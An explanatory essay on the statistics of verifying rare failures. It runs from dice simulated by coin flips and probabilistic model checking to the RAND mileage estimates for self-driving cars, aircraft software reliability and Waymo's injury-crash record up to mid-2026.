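Suppose the harmful event is a fatal car crash, and its probability should be one in 100 million per trial. Knowing the car's whole distribution to within 0.01 in total variation distance can't show that the car is safe enough, because a car whose distribution is that close to the correct one could still crash fatally in 1% of trials, a million times too often.

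Estimating only the probability that matters does not help by itself. The number of trials no longer depends on how many outcomes the system has, but it still depends heavily on how rare the outcome in question is. After 18,445 runs without a crash, Okamoto's bound shows only that the probability of a crash is below 1%. Lowering ε to one in 100 million raises the number of runs to about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. A test designed for rare events needs far fewer runs, but still hundreds of millions.

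### A die built from coin flips

The trials are needed only because the tester treats the system as a closed box. A tester who knows the mechanism and the probability of each random step can calculate the output distribution without any trials.

In 1976 Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao described a program that simulates a die by flipping a fair coin. The first flip decides whether the result will be low (1, 2 or 3) or high (4, 5 or 6). The program then flips twice more, which gives four equally likely results. Three of these each select a different one of the three remaining faces. If the fourth comes up, the program repeats the two flips.

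Let x be the probability of getting a 1 once the program has chosen the low half. The next two flips give a 1 with probability 1/4, and with probability 1/4 they return the program to where it was before them. So x = 1/4 + x/4, which gives x = 1/3. The first flip chooses the low half with probability 1/2, so a 1 comes up with probability 1/6. The same calculation works for the other five faces. The average number of flips t after the first one satisfies t = 2 + t/4, so t is 8/3 and the program uses 11/3 flips on average. Knuth and Yao proved that no program can simulate a fair die with fewer coin flips on average.

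A *probabilistic model checker* does this kind of calculation automatically. It lists every state a program can reach and the probabilities of moving between states, then solves the resulting equations. *Dice Programs* is a worked example for PRISM, a widely used tool of this kind. Knuth and Yao's die has 13 reachable states, and in 22 rounds of calculation PRISM calculates a probability of 1/6 for each face, accurate to six decimal places. Estimating the probability of just one face that accurately by rolling the die would take about 530 billion rolls.

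Rare events cause little difficulty in such a calculation. The chance that the die is still undecided is just under one in a million after 21 flips and below one in 100 million after 29. Those eight extra flips reduce the uncertainty more than a hundredfold, whereas a tester rolling the die would need more than ten thousand times as many rolls to get the same reduction.

PRISM can also analyse the sum of two such dice. The example runs two copies of the program side by side without fixing the order of their flips, so PRISM calculates the lowest and highest probability of each total over all possible orders. The lowest and highest are equal for every total, ranging from 1/36 for a 2 to 1/6 for a 7. The pair uses 22/3 flips on average, or about 7.3. Knuth and Yao found a program that produces the total directly with an average of 79/18 flips, or about 4.4, and PRISM confirms that figure.

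The lowest and highest probabilities often differ. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a machine with two ways to do a task. The safe procedure succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise sends the machine back to the start. The risky one succeeds half the time and otherwise fails completely. The machine's probability of succeeding without ever failing ranges from 50% to 100%, depending on how it chooses. Forejt and colleagues recommend calculating the same range when the behaviour of the environment is unknown. This gives a worst-case guarantee, which can be too weak to be useful.

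Size is another limit, because each added component multiplies the number of states. Younes and Simmons (2006), in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, gave this as a reason to sample runs instead, even though sampling can only limit the chance of a wrong answer. PRISM also offers four sampling methods, including Wald's test.

### One proof for every number of faces

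Verifying a six-sided die with a model checker does not show that a seven-sided one is correct. *Verifying Sampling Algorithms via Distributional Invariants* (Batz, Katoen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that covers all sizes at once. The method is to find an *invariant*, here a statement about the probabilities that is true at the start and stays true after every pass through the program's loop.

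They applied it to the Fast Dice Roller, an algorithm by Jérémie Lumbroso that uses fair coin flips to produce a random whole number from 0 to n − 1. The program keeps two numbers: c, which will become the result, and v, the number of values c could have. It starts with v = 1 and c = 0. In each pass, it doubles both and adds 1 to c if the coin shows heads. If c is n or more, it subtracts n from both. It repeats these steps until v is at least n.

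For n = 6, three flips make c equally likely to be any number from 0 to 7. If c is 5 or less, the program returns it. If c is 6 or 7, subtracting 6 leaves 0 or 1 with equal probability, and v becomes 2. The program continues from there, which takes one fewer flip than starting again.

The invariant is that, for any given v, all possible values of c are equally likely. This is true at the start, when c can only be 0. Doubling c and adding a fair coin flip turns each value into two equally likely ones. Subtracting n lowers all the values that are too large by the same amount, so they stay equally likely among themselves. The invariant therefore holds after any number of passes, and whenever the program stops, every number from 0 to n − 1 has the same probability. Batz and colleagues proved this for every n, which no finite number of checks with PRISM could do.

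Their proof does not show that the program stops, because a program that looped forever would also satisfy the invariant. They therefore state the full result on the assumption that the loop ends with probability 1, which they strongly conjecture. An informal argument supports this conjecture. Repeated doubling soon brings v to at least n but still less than 2n, so more than half of the possible values of c are small enough for the program to stop. As this repeats, the chance that the program is still running shrinks towards zero.

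Batz and colleagues also verified a program for loaded dice, again assuming that it stops. To produce three results with weights 3, 2 and 1, the program adds a fourth with weight 2 so that the total is 8, a power of two. It starts again whenever the fourth result comes up.

All these results assume that the coin is fair. If Knuth and Yao's program uses a coin that shows heads 51% of the time, then with the branches as PRISM lists them, a 1 comes up with probability 17.2% and a 6 with probability 15.7%. John von Neumann found a remedy, which Batz and colleagues use as their first example. The program flips the biased coin twice, keeps the first result if the two differ, and otherwise tries again. Heads followed by tails is exactly as likely as tails followed by heads, whatever the bias, so the kept results are fair. The remedy still assumes that the flips are independent and the bias stays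 the same, and no proof about a program can show that a physical coin behaves that way.

### When the model itself comes from data

For a car in traffic, nearly all of the system is physical. Engineers have the image recogniser's code, but nobody knows the exact probabilities of the images it will receive, which depend on the weather, the road and what other people do. A model checker needs those probabilities for its calculations.

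Engineers can estimate the missing probabilities and then calculate with the estimates. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* while keeping track of the uncertainty. They assumed that the vehicle's controller and physics are known and only its perception is unknown. They divided the possible positions into small tiles, collected position estimates in each tile, and counted how often each size of error occurred. Their model contains a confidence interval for the probability of each error, rather than a single value. The model checker then uses the worst combination of probabilities that the intervals allow.

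This guarantees, with a chosen confidence in the data, that the vehicle completes its task safely with at least a certain probability. In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, while noise disturbed its estimate of the target's position. The model had 576 tiles with 200 estimates each. For an agent starting in the far corner, the guaranteed probability of success was 69%.

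Such a guarantee holds only where perception works as it did when the researchers collected the data. For a new environment, Peper and colleagues gather new data and calculate, for each tile, the probability that the true error probabilities still lie within the old intervals. They then replace the original confidence level with the median of these probabilities over all tiles. If the model fits the new data badly, the guaranteed probability of success stays the same, but the confidence in it falls.

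In four sets of 1,000 runs in the original environment, this confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. The agent reached the target every time, although the guaranteed success probability was only 58%. Peper and colleagues then added a constant error to the estimates. In the ten environments they report, the agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs, and the confidence was zero in all ten, which correctly indicated that the guarantee no longer applied. But these changes were drastic. They left out smaller changes, which are the easiest for an engineer to overlook, because they could not establish whether the model still covered them.

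The median is also generous, because up to half of the tiles can fit worse than the median and the vehicle may spend most of its time in those tiles. Peper and colleagues rejected the minimum because tiles with little data would lower it, but the minimum is the cautious choice if safety depends on every tile.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the size of the tiles. In a separate comparison, tiles one unit wide gave a guaranteed success probability of 3.6%, and tiles half a unit wide gave 99.98%. Smaller tiles mean more states and more data to collect. That is already hard with the two dimensions in these tests, and a car among other cars, cyclists and pedestrians involves far more dimensions.

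The intervals come from trials, which can still miss rare errors. A perception error that occurs 1% of the time has a 13% chance of never appearing among the 200 estimates for a tile. An error with a probability of one in 100 million would almost certainly not appear in any of the model's 115,200 estimates.

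## From dice to crashes: the number of trials for a rare event

About 1.10 people died per 100 million miles of driving in the United States in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Driving a mile is therefore a little like rolling a die with about 100 million faces, one of which is a death. To show that an automated car is as safe as human drivers by this measure, a tester has to show that it is no more likely than they are to have a death in each mile driven.

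The comparison ignores crashes that kill several people at once, but these are fairly rare. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026) reports 39,254 deaths in 36,297 fatal crashes, so counting crashes instead of deaths would lower the rate by less than a tenth. The comparison also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, which isn't true of real roads but keeps the arithmetic short.

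### Trials without a failure

Let p be the failure probability. If trials are independent, a system passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester chooses n so that a system that fails with probability p would pass them all only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). The numerator is −2.996, and for small p the denominator is almost exactly −p, so:

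n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It is accurate even for fairly common events. Showing that a die rolls a six at most one time in six takes 17 rolls without a six by the exact formula and 18 by the rule. Showing that a car leaves its lane in at most 1% of miles takes 299 miles without a departure by the exact formula and 300 by the rule. For a limit of one death per 100 million miles, the rule gives 300 million miles without a death.

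A different confidence level changes only the constant, to 4.6 for 99% confidence and 0.69 for 50%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the results for software that must meet an international safety standard. To claim fewer than one failure per 100 million hours, an operator needs records of 300 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or 460 million at 99%. Koopman and Wagner's 401.4 million miles for New York's taxis also come from this formula, as 2.996 times 134 million.

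Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the tester must notice every failure. If the tester notices only half of them, a clean record has to be twice as long to support the same claim. This matters little for deaths, which rarely go unrecorded, but it matters a lot for small collisions.

The zero-failure test also often fails cars that are safer than the limit. A car exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, as intended. But a car twice as safe passes only 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe passes 74% of the time. A car has to be about 13 times as safe as the limit to have an 80% chance of passing.

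### What one or two failures cost

A tester can allow for some failures by planning a longer test. Let m = np be the expected number of failures in n trials. When p is small, the chance of no failures is e^(−m), the chance of exactly one is me^(−m), and the chance of exactly two is (m²/2)e^(−m). To allow one failure, the tester needs a test so long that a system at the limit would have no more than one failure only 5% of the time:

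e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05

The solution is m = 4.74, so allowing one failure raises n from 3/p to 4.74/p. Allowing two raises it to 6.30/p, and allowing ten raises it to 17/p. For the die with 100 million faces, the test takes 300 million rolls if no deaths are allowed, 474 million if one is allowed, and 630 million if two are allowed.

The tester has to choose the permitted number of failures before the test starts. If the tester begins with the zero-failure test and extends it to a total of 474 million miles after a death, a car at the limit gets a second chance to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. A further extension after a second death raises it to 9.4%.

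### Estimating a rare probability

An upper limit does not tell the tester what the failure probability actually is. For a rare event, the margin of error has to be a share of the probability itself, such as plus or minus 20%. In the formula for the frequency of one face of a die, n = z²p(1 − p)/e², the margin e becomes rp, where r is the relative margin. Since 1 − p is practically 1 for a rare event, this gives:

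n ≈ z²/(pr²)

The expected number of failures, np, is then z²/r², which does not depend on p. A tester who wants a 20% margin at 95% confidence needs to see about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures. A 10% margin takes 384 failures and a 5% margin takes 1,537. Rarer failures take more trials to reach the same count. For sixes on an ordinary die, 480 rolls are enough for a 20% margin, while the die with 100 million faces needs 9.6 billion.

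This makes very safe systems the hardest to measure. If engineers make a car ten times safer, estimating its new death rate to within 20% takes ten times as many miles, because it still requires observing 96 deaths.

### The RAND calculations

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied these formulas to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They used the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To convert miles into years, they imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, or 21.9 million miles a year in total.

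Kalra and Paddock first asked how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The exact formula gives ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, which would take the fleet 12.5 years. One death would raise the total to 435 million miles. They mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components. By that standard, 64 million miles would be enough, but a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would pass half the time.

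The paper next calculates how far the cars would have to drive to measure a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%. This takes about 96 deaths, which at that rate would occur over 96.04/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 8.8 billion. The fleet would need 400 years to drive that far.

The last calculation concerns a car that really is 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Let λ be the car's death rate per mile and H the human rate. Over n miles, the car causes λn deaths on average, with a standard deviation of √(λn). Human drivers would cause Hn. To claim an improvement at 95% confidence, the tester needs a death count at least 1.645 standard deviations below the human figure. (The multiplier is lower than 1.96 because only an error in one direction matters.) If the average gap, (H − λ)n, is to be exactly that large, then:

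n = λ(1.645/(H − λ))²

This comes to 4.97 billion miles, over which the car would cause about 43 deaths and human drivers about 54. But the average result lies exactly on the limit, so about half of all such tests would fail to show an improvement that really exists. To raise the power of the test to 80%, Kalra and Paddock added another 0.842 standard deviations to the gap:

n = λ((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ))²

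The result is 11.3 billion miles, or about 520 years for the fleet. Over that distance, the car would cause about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124. The RAND report and its journal version both give two answers to the same question, 5 billion and 11 billion miles, but the test with 5 billion miles has a power of only 50%.

Human drivers cover such distances quickly because there are so many of them. Americans drove 3.29 trillion miles in 2024, or about 9 billion a day. At that rate, they cover 275 million miles in about 44 minutes and 11.3 billion in about 30 hours.

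### A correction for large improvements

Both of RAND's figures for the 20% improvement are slightly too low. The formula uses the spread of the safer car's death count to decide which results would be too good for a car no better than a human driver. Over 11.3 billion miles, the safer car's count has a spread of about 10 deaths. The human-level car would cause more deaths, so its count would have a larger spread, about 11, and it would pass about 7% of the time instead of 5%. Using the right spread for each car raises the required distance from 11.3 billion miles to about 13 billion.

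The error matters much more for cars that are far safer than human drivers, because the bell curve poorly describes a death count that averages less than one. The table compares RAND's formula with a calculation that keeps one error rate at no more than 5% and the other at about 20%.

| True improvement over human drivers | Miles by RAND's formula | Miles with the error rates kept |
|---|---|---|
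| 5% | 215 billion | 223 billion |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 13 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million |

The 70 million miles in the last row cannot be right, since even a car that never kills anybody would have to drive 275 million miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Correcting the figure strengthens RAND's conclusion that test driving cannot show whether cars are at least as safe as human drivers before they go on sale. Kalra and Paddock called the 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement "almost ludicrous".

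A regulator could also require only a *non-inferiority test*, which Kalra and Paddock mention. This test has to show that the car is no more than a small margin worse than human drivers. If the regulator tolerated a death rate up to 10% above the human one, and the car was really 20% safer than human drivers, their formula would give about 5 billion miles instead of 11.3 billion. The fleet would still need 230 years to drive that distance.

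### Injuries and crashes

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so estimating their rates takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock used rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
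| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11.3 billion (about 520 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) said that crashes might be a better measure than deaths. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough to show at 95% confidence that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human driver. A hundred cars could drive that far in a year at 10,000 miles each.

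Bishop's measure is a good way to find out early that a car is bad. Using it as evidence that a car rarely kills requires assuming that the car's crashes are no more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers. In 2024, about one reported crash in 170 killed somebody. A car that crashed half as often as human drivers because it avoided gentle bumps in car parks, but hit pedestrians just as often as they do, would do well on this measure and save hardly any lives.

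Bishop's million miles must also be free of crashes, which is a demanding condition. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. With two events, the 95% upper confidence limit on the injury-crash rate is 6.30 divided by the distance, or about 480 per 100 million miles. That is roughly six times the reported rate of people injured in ordinary traffic, so the record could not show that the cars were as safe as human drivers. Driverless fleets have driven much farther since then.

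Human crash rates are uncertain because many crashes are never reported to the police. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the true human rates could be about 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. If a company records every minor collision involving its cars and compares the total with police reports about human drivers, the cars will look less safe by comparison than they are.

### A benchmark that moves

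At the 2025 death rate of 1.10, the three RAND figures are almost unchanged at 272 million, 8.7 billion and 11.2 billion miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimated rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise them to 294 million, 9.4 billion and 12.1 billion. The rate for the whole year will probably be higher, because the second half is usually deadlier. In 2025, the rate was 1.05 for the first six months and 1.10 for the year.

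Although the rate differed little between 2013 and 2025, it rose from 1.08 in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021 and then fell by 20% in four years. No robot fleet of the size that RAND imagined contributed to that fall, which is as large as the improvement the 11-billion-mile test is supposed to detect. A car that was 20% safer than human drivers were in 2021 would have been only about as safe as human drivers were in 2025.

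Kalra and Paddock warned that the human rate changes over time and that one year's count is only an estimate of the underlying rate. The second problem is minor for deaths, because with more than 36,000 a year, chance shifts the national rate by only about 1%. The choice of comparison has a much larger effect. The national rate includes motorcyclists, 6,228 of whom died in 2024. Excluding their deaths lowers that year's rate from 1.19 to about 1.0 and raises the zero-failure distance from 252 million miles to about 300 million. Among the states, NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A car would need to drive 637 million miles without a death to match Rhode Island's drivers and 188 million to match New Mexico's.

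Kalra and Paddock (2016) point out in *Driving to safety*, the journal version of the report, that the car will also change during a test lasting many years, because developers will fix the faults that testing reveals. They hope the changes will be improvements, but think that proving the modified car safe might take still more miles.

### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft engineers had met the same difficulty decades earlier, with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli write that life-critical software is usually required to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. Software does not wear out, so its faults are present from the start and cause a failure when an input during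 a flight triggers them.

A system that fails on average once in a billion hours would run for about 114,000 years before its first failure. Butler and Finelli's main example was ten times stricter, with a failure probability of one in a billion for a whole ten-hour flight. One such unit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. The average wait for the first failure would be 114,000 years with ten units running side by side, and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten units.

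These are average waits for a single failure, and one failure is weak evidence of the rate. Showing at 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one unit. In an appendix, Butler and Finelli worked out a test that ends at a fixed number of failures and rejects the system if they come too soon. Suppose the tester wants to tell a good system, which averages ten billion hours between failures, from a bad one that fails ten times as often. If the test ends at the first failure and rejects only 5% of good systems, it accepts about 60% of bad ones. Waiting for three failures lowers that share to about 1%, but 10,000 good units running at once would take 342 years on average to produce three failures in total.

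### Why repairs do not shorten the wait

When a program fails, engineers normally find the fault, repair it and carry on testing, so the time between failures tends to grow. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this trend to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. If such predictions were trustworthy, the tester would not need to start counting from zero after every change.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had recorded the failure probabilities of six programs as they removed bugs. In one program, the probability fell from 0.98 per input at the first bug to 0.00077 at the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the six values implies that each repair divides the failure probability by about four.

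They then extended the line to the aircraft requirement. A flight-control program that receives ten inputs per second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To fail on only one flight in a billion, it may fail on only one input in 360 trillion, a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. According to the fitted line, the program would reach this level after 23 repairs. But engineers have to find the 23rd bug before they can repair it, and its predicted probability is 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. At ten inputs per second, the bug would take about 340,000 years on average to appear.

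Waiting for one failure of the finished program would take 1.14 million years, and the model cuts that only to about a third. The saving is small because the last bug the engineers have to find is nearly as rare as the failures that the requirement still permits. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. All these figures rest on the generous assumption that a trend fitted to programs with failure probabilities above one in a million continues down to a few in a quadrillion, which no feasible test could check. The trend also breaks if a repair introduces a new fault.

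Testing faster than real time helps more, at least for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test ten inputs per second, the ten-hour requirement takes 1.3 years of testing for one expected failure. The number of inputs for a given failure probability per input stays the same, but each takes a tenth of a second instead of a day. A flight controller already handles ten or more inputs per second in normal use, so there is little room to speed up its testing. Butler and Finelli added that the tester also has to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

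They combined the two ideas for a system that receives one input per minute, is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, and is tested a thousand times faster than real time. Finding the last bug would still take 19 to 66 years, depending on the program. They also rejected the idea that separately written programs could check one another, because nobody can show by testing that such programs fail independently.

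### Event rates and the trials they require

The table gives the number of trials needed for 95% confidence for events from a die roll to an aircraft software failure. The driving figures use US crash and injury rates for 2024 and death rates for 2025.

| Event | Probability per trial | Upper limit, no failures | Upper limit, one failure | Upper limit, two failures | Estimate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
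| A six on a fair die | 1 in 6 rolls | 17 | 27 | 36 | 480 |
| Good car leaves its lane | 1 in 100 miles | 299 | 473 | 628 | 9,500 |
| Reported crash | 1 in 533,000 miles | 1.6 million | 2.5 million | 3.4 million | 51 million |
| Reported injury | 1 in 1.35 million miles | 4.0 million | 6.4 million | 8.5 million | 130 million |
| Death | 1 in 91 million miles | 272 million | 431 million | 572 million | 8.7 billion |
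| Aircraft software failure | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion | 96 billion |

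## What road driving can supply, and what it has shown by 2026

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", because test cars could not cover enough miles before going on sale. Since then Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has driven 271.3 million *rider-only miles*, on public roads without a human driver. That is almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test without a death would require. But people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, and the company drove nearly all of these miles after opening its service to the public.

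### Fleet size, speed and hours

RAND's 100 hypothetical cars drive 24 hours a day at an average of 25 miles per hour, so each covers 600 miles a day. Real robotaxis have to charge and wait for passengers. NHTSA (2026) estimated Waymo's fleet at 3,067 vehicles in January 2026. By Waymo's count, the fleet's total rose from about 170 million miles at the end of 2025 to just over 220 million at the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). That is roughly 180 miles a day for each car, or about seven hours of driving at RAND's average speed. At this pace, 100 cars would take about 42 years to drive 275 million miles, instead of 12.5.

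Waymo, with thousands of cars, was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026, or about 208 million a year. At that rate, it would cover 275 million miles in 16 months, but it would need 42 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles required to measure a human-level death rate to within 20%. Showing a 20% improvement over human drivers would take more than 60 years.

Adding cars is the only way to gather miles much faster. Pedestrians and other drivers limit how fast a test on a public road can run, so nobody can speed it up as Butler and Finelli could with slow software. Cars cover more miles per hour on a motorway, but those miles provide no evidence about how they handle junctions and pedestrians.

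### The risk to other people on the road

Every trial on a public road puts at risk people who have not agreed to take part. Over 275 million miles, a car as dangerous as a human driver would cause three deaths on average. If those miles replace trips in ordinary cars, total deaths stay about the same, but miles driven only for testing add to them. A car twice as dangerous would cause six deaths on average, the first after about 46 million miles, and a test that counts deaths cannot detect the danger until the car has killed someone.

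A crash may also stop developers from finishing the test. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, describes two crashes that ended whole programmes. In 2018 an Uber development vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian. In 2023 another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned beneath it (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). One crash is very weak evidence of a crash rate. But like the corrupted packet in Hollander's router, it can prove a fault, because no acceptable driver drives on with a person under the car.

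Crash statistics leave out some harm. The Verge Today mentions a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos jammed major intersections by stopping where the traffic lights had gone dark.

### Miles with a supervisor

Developers can protect the public by having a trained driver in the car take over when something goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock noted that nearly all test driving in 2016 worked this way. The crash record then measures the car and the driver together. Suppose the car makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 miles and the driver corrects 99 errors out of 100. Together they will crash once in 10 million miles on average. A car that errs ten times as often, with a driver who misses only one error in 1,000, will have the same crash rate.

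Developers can also examine each takeover and work out what the car would have done on its own. This uses much more of the information from a supervised mile, but the outcome of each takeover is a model's prediction rather than an observation.

Supervision can also introduce danger. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that watching an automated system is monotonous, which makes it hard for drivers to stay attentive, and that many drivers trust such systems too much. The Uber car that killed the pedestrian in 2018 had a supervisor at the wheel. A car's record with a supervisor can therefore be better or worse than its record without one. For the same reason, no number of miles driven with assistance systems that need an alert driver, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, can show how safe a driverless car is.

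### New software, old miles

Calculations of how many test miles are needed assume that the system stays the same throughout. But companies update their software often, and miles driven with an older version are evidence about a system no longer on the road. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since one bad update could make a safe car dangerous overnight. Henry Liu, who heads the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, also doubted that it makes sense to compare human drivers with a record spanning versions 1.0 to 3.0.

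Suppose a company makes a major update every three months and restarts its count of miles and deaths each time. At 4 million miles a week, each version drives about 52 million miles. If nobody dies, the rule of three gives an upper bound on that version's death rate of 5.8 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the national rate.

Waymo pools all its rider-only miles, even though they come from many versions of its driving system. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data in each part, that recent miles dominate the total, and that studies of automatic emergency braking often pool several manufacturers. More than 80% of the miles do date from 2025 and 2026. But the pooled result is still an average, and the newest version can be worse than that average.

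In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update could be the cause. Waymo did not address that directly, but Trent Victor, its director of safety research, said that every major update goes through rigorous testing and review, including simulation. A new version has no road record on its first day, so all the new evidence has to come from that testing.

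### Evidence that comes after release

Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It drove 74,000 driverless miles there that year, according to company figures that Teoh and colleagues cite. At the rate Waymo now uses for human drivers in Phoenix, 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average 0.007 such crashes over that distance. Even a car with ten times that crash rate would have had a 93% chance of driving that far without one.

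Waymo (2023) reported on its first million rider-only miles in February 2023, more than two years after the service opened. The cars had been in two collisions serious enough for a police report. The human rate across all of Waymo's areas is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Showing that a car does better takes about 14 million miles without such a crash, a distance Waymo did not reach until 2024.

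Kalra and Paddock expected that the evidence might come late. They suggested running pilot studies before widespread use, with liability shared among developers, insurers, the government and consumers, and designing regulation to change as results came in. Waymo's gradual growth from one city to several has worked somewhat like a pilot study, but its passengers and other road users took part before anybody could measure the risk. Waymo calls its crash statistics retrospective. Before deploying a version, it uses a *safety case*, a structured argument that draws on other tests and analyses, to decide whether the version is ready.

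### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on its public data hub. The comparison covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, with 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo's cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

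Waymo reports a reduction of 94.82%, or 55 fewer crashes. This implies that human drivers would have had 55/0.9482, or 58, crashes and that Waymo's cars had three. The three are all the crashes in which a moving or waiting Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

With so small a count, chance matters. The exact Poisson method finds the range of long-run averages that are compatible with three crashes. If the true average for this distance were 0.62, three or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 8.77, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, since:

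e^(−8.77)(1 + 8.77 + 8.77²/2 + 8.77³/6) = 0.025

Dividing both limits by 271.3 gives a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. Even the upper end is 85% below the human rate. The table shows the same calculation for two outcomes that are more common.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
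|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

These intervals cover only random variation in Waymo's own count, so the comparison depends heavily on the human figures. Waymo derives them from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways and vehicles other than passenger vehicles, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves both of them. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing the number of crashes by total mileage would make human drivers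 look almost twice as safe.

Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that drivers do not report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries. It takes the severity of its own crashes from police reports because the human figures also come from them (Waymo, 2025).

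San Francisco strongly affects the result. Its human rate of 0.39 serious crashes per million miles is about four times that of Phoenix, so it accounts for more than half of the 58 expected crashes with less than a third of the miles. The conclusion does not depend on that city, because outside San Francisco Waymo's cars had one serious crash where human drivers would have had about 25. The improvement would disappear only if the estimated human rate were more than six times the true rate.

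The hub's earlier releases show how quickly Waymo could gather new evidence after a software update. The December 2025 and March 2026 releases also imply a total of three serious crashes, so Waymo confirmed none in the first half of 2026, over about 100 million miles in which human drivers would have had about 20. Over the second quarter's miles alone, human drivers would have had about eight, and a car as dangerous as a human driver would have had none only 0.03% of the time. So even if Waymo had started counting from zero on April 1, it would have had good evidence about serious injuries by the end of June.

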